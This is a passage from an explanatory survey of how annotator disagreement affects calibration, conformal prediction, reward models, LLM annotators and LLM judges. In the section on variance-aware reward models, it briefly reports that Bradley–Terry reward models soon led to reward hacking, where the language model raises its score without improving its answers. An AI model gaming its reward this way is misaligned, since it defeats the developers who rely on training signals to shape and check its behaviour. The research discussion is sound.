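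Votes, by contrast, are wrong in the same direction on every ambiguous photo, so using more photos does not cancel the error. Using more voters makes it worse, because a larger vote picks the majority answer more consistently. Tao and colleagues observed this in CIFAR-10H, where ECE after fitting the temperature to votes rose as they added annotators. A dataset with one label per instance from a randomly assigned annotator may therefore be better for calibration than one that keeps only many annotators' combined answers.

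The table gives ECE against sampled labels for one network on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | No scaling | Fitted to votes | Fitted to one random label | Fitted to label distributions | Fitted to smoothed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25.9% | 18.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
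| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

More flexible methods did not help when Tao and colleagues fitted them to votes. Dirichlet calibration, which can adjust each category's score using all the others, had a higher ECE than temperature scaling on seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. When they fitted it to label distributions instead, its ECE was 55% to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling fitted to votes. A method that set a separate temperature for each instance did worse than a single temperature in all eight cases, because it was also fitted to votes.

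The two medical datasets provide weaker evidence because their annotations are simulated. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues generated nine labels per image from a table of error rates that depend only on the image's recorded diagnosis. Every melanoma has a 73% chance of being labeled "melanoma", however difficult it is to diagnose. This is class-conditional noise, so these experiments do not test whether the methods can handle ambiguity that varies between images of the same disease. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest chest X-ray datasets with labels from several radiologists as a better test.

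The last column of the table shows a method that uses only votes. It smooths each vote label by one minus the average probability the network assigns to the votes. If that average is 80%, the method spreads 20% of each label equally over all the categories. This works only if the amount of smoothing roughly matches the disagreement among annotators. A network that assigned 99.9% to every vote label would produce almost no smoothing, however much the annotators disagreed. On ISIC 2019, the method reduced the ECE of a second network only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while a temperature fitted to label distributions reduced it to 7.1%.

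### Keeping or dropping ECE

Baan and colleagues recommend not measuring calibration against the majority label when people inherently disagree. Tao and colleagues reply that ECE against sampled labels is practical because it measures how overconfident a model will seem to a user who compares its predictions with one person's answers. Using sampled labels also removes the oracle paradox, which results from using the majority vote as the reference.

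A low ECE against sampled labels does not show that a model's predictions are accurate for individual instances. Predicting 79% "cat" for every photo in the half-and-half collection gives an ECE of zero, although the distribution error is 0.19 on each photo. Tao and colleagues found a similar discrepancy with isotonic regression, which replaces the model's confidence with the average annotator share among predictions of similar confidence. On ChaosNLI with the language model DeBERTa, isotonic regression had the lowest ECE, at 2.15%, compared with 11.63% for a temperature fitted to votes. But its cross-entropy with the human distributions was higher (0.94 compared with 0.90), and its Brier score was also worse.

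ECE computed against sampled labels can detect general overconfidence, but it is a poor way to choose the model that best predicts how people will split on each item. Tao and colleagues also report cross-entropy and the Brier score, which covers most of what Baan and colleagues ask for.

ECE against votes can still make sense on the hidden-label reading if a large vote reliably gives the correct answer. Tao and colleagues accept that calibrating to sampled labels can worsen ECE against votes, but argue that this rarely matters because the two measures agree when labels are unambiguous. Their argument does not cover photos that have a factual answer but that annotators disagree on.

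### Overlapping classes

Even with the right labels, a single temperature may not calibrate every prediction. In the half-and-half collection, a network that gives "cat" 99.9% for every photo needs a high temperature to reduce that to 60% on the blurred photos and a lower one to reduce it to 98% on the sharp photos. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that the problem is worse for interpolating classifiers with many classes.

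Their simplest example has k classes arranged in pairs along a line, with the pairs far apart. Within each pair, the instances of one class are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those of the other from α to 1 + α. If α is 0.4, the two classes overlap between 0.4 and 1. An instance there is equally likely to belong to either class, so the best any classifier can do is give each class a probability of 50%.

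An interpolating classifier is confident in the recorded label of every training instance, including those in the overlap. Chidambaram and Ge also assume that the score for that label stays high close to the training instance, and that the other classes' scores are about equal. When a new instance is near a training instance of the first class, the classifier therefore gives that class nearly all the probability. It gives the second class, which is just as likely, about as little as the classes that are impossible there.

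Raising the temperature reduces the excess confidence but spreads the probability it removes over all the other classes. Suppose there are ten classes and the model gives the nine unrecorded ones equal scores. In the overlap, the temperature with the lowest loss gives the recorded class 50% and each of the others 5.6%, although one of those others should also have 50%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct probabilities is 1.10 nats, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess. With 1,000 classes, the figures are 3.45 and 6.21. Instances outside the overlap need a low temperature, so a temperature chosen for the whole dataset does even worse in the overlap.

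The theorem states that the average divergence is at least of the order of

(1 − α − 1/k) × log k

even if one chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the correct probabilities. For a fixed amount of overlap, the error grows with the number of classes at the same rate as the error of a random guess. If α is close to 1, the classes barely overlap and the theorem guarantees no error. Chidambaram and Ge extend the result to higher dimensions, provided that many of the classes each overlap substantially with a limited number of others.

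This is consistent with the success of a single temperature on CIFAR-10H. The theorem describes what happens as the number of classes becomes large, while CIFAR-10H has only ten, and annotators agree on most of its images. That success was also measured by ECE, which covers only the top category, whereas the theorem concerns the whole distribution. A single temperature left room for improvement in cross-entropy, which depends on all of it. Dirichlet calibration fitted to label distributions reduced the cross-entropy for ResNet-50 from 0.293 to 0.271.

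### Mixup as an alternative

Chidambaram and Ge instead recommend training with mixup, which blends training instances and their labels. Where classes overlap, many pairs of instances from different classes blend to nearly the same point, so the network has to give both classes some probability there. They prove that, in the example with intervals, the average divergence stays below a constant that does not depend on α or the number of classes. In d dimensions, their proof needs stronger assumptions about the data and a version of mixup that blends d + 1 instances at once, which is impractical for images.

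They tested both approaches on two classes of points, where each point has 300 features. The classes overlap more when their averages are closer together.

| Difference per feature | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Cross-entropy, mixup | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

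Mixup had a worse ECE when the classes barely overlapped but a much better one when they overlapped heavily. Blending five points at a time lowered the ECE to 0.10 in the last row but raised it to 0.20 in the first, so the best amount of blending depends on how ambiguous the data are.

The cross-entropies for temperature scaling are suspiciously high. With two classes, a high enough temperature brings every prediction close to 50%, for a loss of 0.69, so a temperature fitted properly to held-out data should not produce a loss of 4.30. The tests on CIFAR-10 photographs have the same problem. When the researchers changed half the training labels in each class to the label of a paired class, the loss was 5.95 with temperature scaling and 1.77 with mixup. Giving all ten classes equal probability would have produced a loss of 2.30. These experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of mixup,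 but they do not affect the theorem, which assumes the best possible temperature.

### When the evaluation labels contain errors

On the hidden-label reading, a model's probabilities should match the frequency of correct answers, which annotators report imperfectly. In October 2026, Hanada and Futami, in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, showed how their mistakes distort ECE in yes-or-no tasks. Let a be the probability that an annotator answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and b the probability of "yes" when that is correct. If a share m of the cases with a certain predicted probability are truly positive, the expected share of "yes" annotations is

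a + (b − a) × m

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.8. A perfectly calibrated model gives some patients a 70% probability of disease, so 70% of them have it. The annotator answers "yes" for 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 59%, of these patients, so the model appears overconfident by 11 points. For patients given a 10% probability, the annotator answers "yes" 17% of the time, so the model's probability appears too low.

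Collecting data from more patients only makes the estimate of 59% more precise. Voting reduces the distortion in this example but does not remove it. If three such annotators make independent mistakes, the majority votes "yes" for 2.8% of healthy patients and 89.6% of sick ones. In the group with a 70% probability of being sick, the majority therefore votes "yes" for 63.6% of patients. Hanada and Futami prove that a fixed rule for combining a set number of labels removes the bias in general only if it recovers the correct answer on average for both classes.

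Their correction replaces each annotation A, coded as 0 or 1, with

U = (A − a) / (b − a)

In the example, a "yes" becomes 1.29 and a "no" becomes −0.14. The average for the group is 0.59 × 1.29 − 0.41 × 0.14, or 0.70, which is the true rate. Researchers can then compute ECE from the corrected values or use them to recalibrate the model. If the error rates are unknown, researchers can estimate them with the Dawid–Skene model if they have three or more annotators. Two annotators are enough if researchers can divide the cases by predicted probability into two groups with different rates of disease.

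The correction depends on strong assumptions. It applies only to two classes and requires that, for a given correct answer, an annotator's error rate is the same at every predicted probability. Uneven noise can easily violate this, because cases that are difficult for annotators are often difficult for the model too. Estimating the error rates also requires annotators to make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if some images mislead everyone. It also requires some prior knowledge of which answers are "yes", such as knowing that a particular annotator answers "yes" more often for positive cases than for negative ones.

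In tests on four tabular datasets, Hanada and Futami simulated annotators whose error rates depended on the class. On census income data, the original models had an average ECE of 6.6% against the correct labels. Temperature scaling on uncorrected annotations raised it to 12.2%, while temperature scaling on corrected annotations lowered it to 3.0%. On a medical expenditure dataset, however, temperature scaling on corrected annotations raised the ECE from 10.7% to 12.1%.

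A test on distinguishing animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10N used real annotations, for which the assumptions may not hold. Recalibrating a model to the annotators' average answers reduced its ECE against those answers from 2.8% to 0.5%, but increased its ECE against the original labels. Recalibrating with the corrected annotations reduced the ECE against the original labels, but raised the ECE against the annotators' answers to 4.3%. Which model is better calibrated therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the original labels or the annotators' answers.

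### Prediction sets that omit plausible labels

A classifier can return a set of possible labels instead of adjusting probabilities. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the recorded label at least a specified share of the time, such as 90%. In a common version, researchers note the probability that the model gave to the recorded label of each held-out instance, then choose a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. The set for a new instance contains every label whose probability reaches the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model if the new instance and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

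If each recorded label is chosen by a vote among annotators, the guarantee applies only to the voted labels. In the half-and-half photo collection, prediction sets containing only "cat" always include the voted label, but they include only 79% of individual annotators' labels.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) measured this shortfall in a dermatology dataset with 1,949 test cases and 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered plausible for each case. The researchers combined these rankings into a probability for each condition, giving more weight to higher ranks. When they calibrated the prediction sets to contain the most probable condition in 73% of cases, the sets covered only 62% of the probability on average. Some sets omitted serious conditions that dermatologists had listed, including melanoma.

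Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels for each held-out case from its combined distribution and uses them in place of the vote. The resulting sets reached the 73% target on average, but their average size rose from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Including the conditions that the smaller sets left out would give a doctor more possibilities to consider.

With one sampled label per case, the standard guarantee applies. Drawing several labels makes the results less dependent on chance, but the repeated cases are no longer exchangeable with a new one. Stutz and colleagues can then prove coverage of only 1 − 2α for a target of 1 − α. At a target of 73%, this guarantees 46%, although the coverage they observed was close to the target. They also give a version with a guarantee close to the original target, but it requires splitting the held-out data again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan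 (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, restore the full 1 − α guarantee for several labels per case by comparing a new case's score with the average score instead of using its rank. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) applies the sampling method to galaxies whose type is ambiguous.

All these guarantees are averages over instances, so coverage can still be uneven. In the photo collection, sets that contain only "cat" would meet a 79% target, but they would include 98% of annotators' labels for the sharp photos and 60% for the blurred ones.

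## Disagreement in the data that trains and tests language models

Chatbot developers use human judgements to train and test their models. People compare two answers to the same request and often disagree about which is better. Yet Xu and colleagues point out that major public preference datasets either have one annotator per comparison or merge several annotators' choices into one label. This causes the same problems as it does for photographs, and the problems can spread because developers use the model that learns from these comparisons to train another model.

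### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a request with two answers and choose the one they think is better. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

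P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is a softmax over two scores, and training minimises the cross-entropy. If a share p of annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when the gap r_A − r_B equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.41 for a 60/40 split and 3.89 for a 98/2 split. If the dataset records A as the certain winner, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the same parameters have to fit many other pairs. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the best gap for the 60/40 split is still 0.41.

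Even the correct gap combines how much better an answer is with how far people agree. Suppose answer A only corrects a typo in answer B. Nearly everyone prefers A, so the gap is 3.89, although the improvement is trivial. If A is instead far more useful to 60% of readers and far less useful to the other 40%, the gap is 0.41.

### Why annotators prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets that mostly contain requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each of its answers from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores gives their preference. Annotators favoured different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most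 a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then examined samples of the contested pairs and assigned each one or more possible causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
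| Request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or defects in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. Disagreements can also arise when one annotator notices a false statement that another misses. The table supports their conclusion, but the researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers labelled the same pairs, they agreed only moderately on the causes.

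### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The gap between the scores a model gave the two responses was similar on contested pairs and on pairs where annotators agreed. For example, one model trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on strongly contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs most annotators considered tied.

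Training on every label mostly reduced the model's confidence on all pairs, although in principle it should teach the model how annotators split on each pair. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

The researchers also tested whether small gaps could identify strongly contested pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a strongly contested pair as more contested than a less contested one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they were trained on. Two much larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

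### What the language model learns

A language model trained on such scores learns to commit to one kind of answer on contested requests as firmly as on clear ones. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum,

odds of A over B = original odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give answer A or answer B, and 60% of people prefer A. With β = 1, the trained model also gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. Even with an accurate reward model, training can therefore turn a modest majority preference, such as 60% of annotators liking longer answers, into nearly uniform behaviour.

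Inflated gaps can also make one quality of an answer wrongly outweigh another. Suppose extra length should add 0.41 to the score but adds 1.3, while a factual error subtracts 1.0. A long answer with the error then scores higher than a short correct one.

### Scores with a variance

One remedy is to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score, as in the models of noisy measurements described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the strength of each annotator's preference. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. These fixed thresholds let the model distinguish a pair of answers on which annotators are indifferent from one on which they are divided, even when both pairs have the same 60/40 split.

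| | Nearly equal answers | Divisive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 1 | 4 |
| Annotators who score A higher | 60% | 60% |
| Tied or nearly tied | 37% | 10% |
| Strong preference for A | 11% | 45% |
| Strong preference for B | 4% | 27% |

On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised the AUROC for identifying contested pairs from 0.46 to 0.62. The text of the answers therefore contains some information about disagreement, but when comparing a contested pair with an uncontested one, the model still ranked them in the wrong order nearly two times in five.

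Many datasets record only which answer won. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that such data cannot fix the scale of the variance. If s is the standard deviation of an answer's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the model predicts

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Adding the same number to every mean does too.

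Their solution uses two anchors, fixed quality thresholds that separate poor, ordinary and good answers. The probabilities that an answer passes each threshold are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its score. If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, an answer that passes the lower one with probability 84% and the upper one with probability 16% must have a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

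In this theory, a larger variance means that people disagree more about an answer. In the experiments, however, each answer's anchor label was a single quality category from one source, either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4. A large predicted variance may therefore mean only that this label was hard to predict, even if people would agree about the answer.

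Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, which all have several judgements per pair. The anchored models generally did best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model and MultiPref as the training data, accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels, 75.9% with majority votes, and 78.4% to 82.1% for the anchored models. With HelpSteer3 as the training data, accuracy was 79.4%, 77.7%, and 79.9% to 83.8%, respectively. Adding a variance without anchors did not consistently improve on Bradley–Terry.

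Results on another benchmark, PPE-P, were weaker. Among models trained on PersonalLLM, the best anchored model reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for soft-label Bradley–Terry. Among those trained on MultiPref, one anchored model scored 58.2%, below soft-label Bradley–Terry at 59.3%. None of the baselines learned from the anchor labels, so the gains may come partly from the extra opinions of other AI models rather than from the variance.

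The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers from a small language model, and a larger reward model graded the choices. The choices improved when the researchers ranked answers by a low quantile of the predicted score, which penalises high variance. An answer with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then ranks below one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variance reflects disagreement, this rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love and others dislike.

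In reinforcement learning, Bradley–Terry with votes and the variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, in which the language model raises its score without improving its answers. The anchored models remained stable.

### Predicting how people will disagree

Developers could avoid collecting many labels for each item if language models could predict how annotators' labels would vary. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, emotions in online comments, and the chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. R1 learned to reason at length partly through rewards for answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics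 problems.

On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority label, the reasoning models did better than chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Chat models usually improved when prompted to reason first, so reasoning itself was not clearly the cause. The reasoning models had a higher average error than these prompted chat models on all five datasets. On four of the five, they still had a lower average error than chat models answering directly when the prompt contained no examples. In a sample of cases where R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions, the researchers found that the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

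This result comes from items selected to have minority shares between one third and one half. On such items, a constant prediction of 50% would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points, while the language models' average errors were 19 to 29 points. A model can therefore do well by predicting values near 50%, without distinguishing the items that divide people from those that don't. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models had no consistent disadvantage. The smaller reasoning models were also trained on text that R1 generated, so only the comparison between the largest pair of models directly tests the effect of training on verifiable answers.

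Asking a language model what percentage of people would choose a label nearly always predicted disagreement better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Small models fine-tuned on human labels did better still on most of the datasets. Disagreement about chatbot answers was especially hard to predict. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.55 for hate speech.

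Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied seven newer open models, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 32B, on ChaosNLI. They measured each model's label probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This is compatible with the findings of Ni and colleagues, who compared differently trained models rather than the same model before and after reasoning.

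They also gave each model reasoning text written by the others. On the MNLI items, the choice of text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of answering model explained 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The text therefore determines the top answer but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability. It mattered little to the distance which model had written the reasoning, though the reasoning itself may still have been useful.

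Kamath and colleagues compared eight reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with people on everyday inferences. The models rarely gave likelihoods near the middle of the scale, and in a follow-up on 30 items, more reasoning effort did not significantly change any median rating. Pooling all eight models' answers brought them closer to the human distribution, but not as close as the answers of a new group of people. Claude Opus 4.6, tested later, gave almost the same number every time. These experiments show that resampling a model is a poor substitute for recruiting different people, but they did not ask models to predict how people's ratings would vary. Reasoning length was more informative than repeated answers, since Gemini 3 tended to reason longer about items on which people disagreed, with a correlation of 0.50.

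### Training on the split

Direct training on human label distributions can improve predictions considerably. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to state a probability for each label. The reward is

(normalised entropy of the human labels) × (1 − Jensen–Shannon distance between the stated and human distributions)

| ChaosNLI, SNLI and MNLI parts | Distance from human labels | Accuracy against the majority |
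|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same reward, weighted by entropy | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model more accurate but worse at predicting how people's labels would split, while training on the full distribution of labels improved both. The distance between the predicted and human distributions shrank less on MSP-Podcast, a collection of emotional speech, where it fell from 0.580 with majority training to 0.544 with distribution training.

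The entropy weight is meant to give contested items more influence, but the training method largely cancels it. For each item, the method samples several answers, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 become 1 and −1, and halving them to 0.4 and 0.3 gives the same result. Multiplying all the rewards for an item by the same weight therefore has almost no effect unless the weight is close to zero. The improvement in the last row of the table may come from variation between training runs or from details of the implementation.

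### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, and treat disagreements with human labels as model errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions this practice. Its three authors, all PhD students in political science, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 published studies. Thirteen language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

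On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha with one another was 0.61, and their alpha with every model except the oldest was between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the coders' average alpha was 0.28 with one another and between 0.29 and 0.44 with those models. The models also tended to disagree with one another on texts that divided the coders, so disagreement among models can help find texts that need human review.

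After the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between people and most recent models also rose. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

Li and colleagues' estimates on ChaosNLI showed that similar agreement does not mean a group of models can replace a group of people. For texts that remain ambiguous, the political scientists recommend reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 speeches clearly contain an argument and another 100 are ambiguous, the share is between 30% and 40%. Forcing each ambiguous speech into a category would produce a single figure that hides this uncertainty.

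### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge that uses the prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs that annotators agreed on. Its choices on contested pairs favoured particular policies, so they would not cancel out over a benchmark as random choices largely would. When one answer in a contested pair complied with the request and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

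The researchers then used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, another benchmark. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always scored compliance higher. For another six, which had several valid interpretations, at least one model asked the user to clarify. The judge scored the clarifying answer lower in five of those six cases. A chatbot designed to ask about unclear requests would therefore score lower on the benchmark.

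A judge can also appear better than people on contested items because of how researchers select those items. Suppose they keep only the items on which two people gave opposite yes-or-no answers. Any third scorer then agrees with exactly one of the two people on every item. Even a coin flip would therefore average 50% agreement with them, while their agreement with each other is zero.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in software engineering benchmarks, a model can appear to agree with human raters better than they agree with one another because it is compared with their median rating, which is less noisy than a single rating. In one benchmark, raters judge how well a commit message, a developer's note about a code change, explains the reason for the change. On contested messages, GPT-4 had an alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.63 with the median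 of six human ratings, while the raters had only 0.40 with one another. When each rater was compared with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. On contested code summaries, a human rater put in the model's place showed an apparent advantage at least as large as GPT-4-turbo's.

Newer models still agreed less with human raters than the raters agreed with each other. The table gives each model's alpha with the median rating over all items, alongside the figure for one human rater compared with the others.

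| What the judge rates | One human rater | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message, description of the change | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, reason for the change | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Python summary, adequacy of content | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These results are less favourable to language models than those from political science, possibly because the tasks differ. The political scientists asked yes-or-no questions with written rules, while the software raters used five-point scales for qualities such as readability. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that agreement can depend heavily on the question even when the items, people and models stay the same. Agreement between five language models and three people was 88% of the human level for task quality,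 but only 58% and 66% for two more subjective criteria.

Running the same language model judge again can reveal randomness in its output, but it is a weak check on the judge's choices because it cannot reveal a preference that the judge applies every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves on 86% of repeated trials but with other judges on only 76%.

### When a task needs one answer

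A chatbot has to send one reply, and a moderator has to keep or remove a post. If the chatbot can't find out what each user wants, it satisfies the most people by always giving the answer the majority prefers, just as the Bayes classifier makes fewer errors than one that samples its labels.

Annotators also disagree on questions with one correct answer. One oddly spelled request in MultiPref asks for three times nine minus seven. One answer claimed that this was impossible to evaluate, and annotators disagreed about which answer was better. The correct result is 20, so that claim is wrong however many people accept it. Voting helps when most annotators are right. But if a persuasive mistake leaves each annotator only 40% likely to be right, a majority vote of five is right just 32% of the time, and an expert or a calculator is more reliable.

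Neither argument requires developers to discard the individual labels before training. Zhang and colleagues' variance model predicted preferences as accurately as a standard model, and in the ChaosNLI experiment, models trained on the full label distribution predicted the majority label more accurately than models trained on that label alone. Keeping the individual labels also lets developers use decision rules other than majority vote. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to refuse a request if even 10% of people consider it dangerous, but a dataset of majority labels does not include that percentage.
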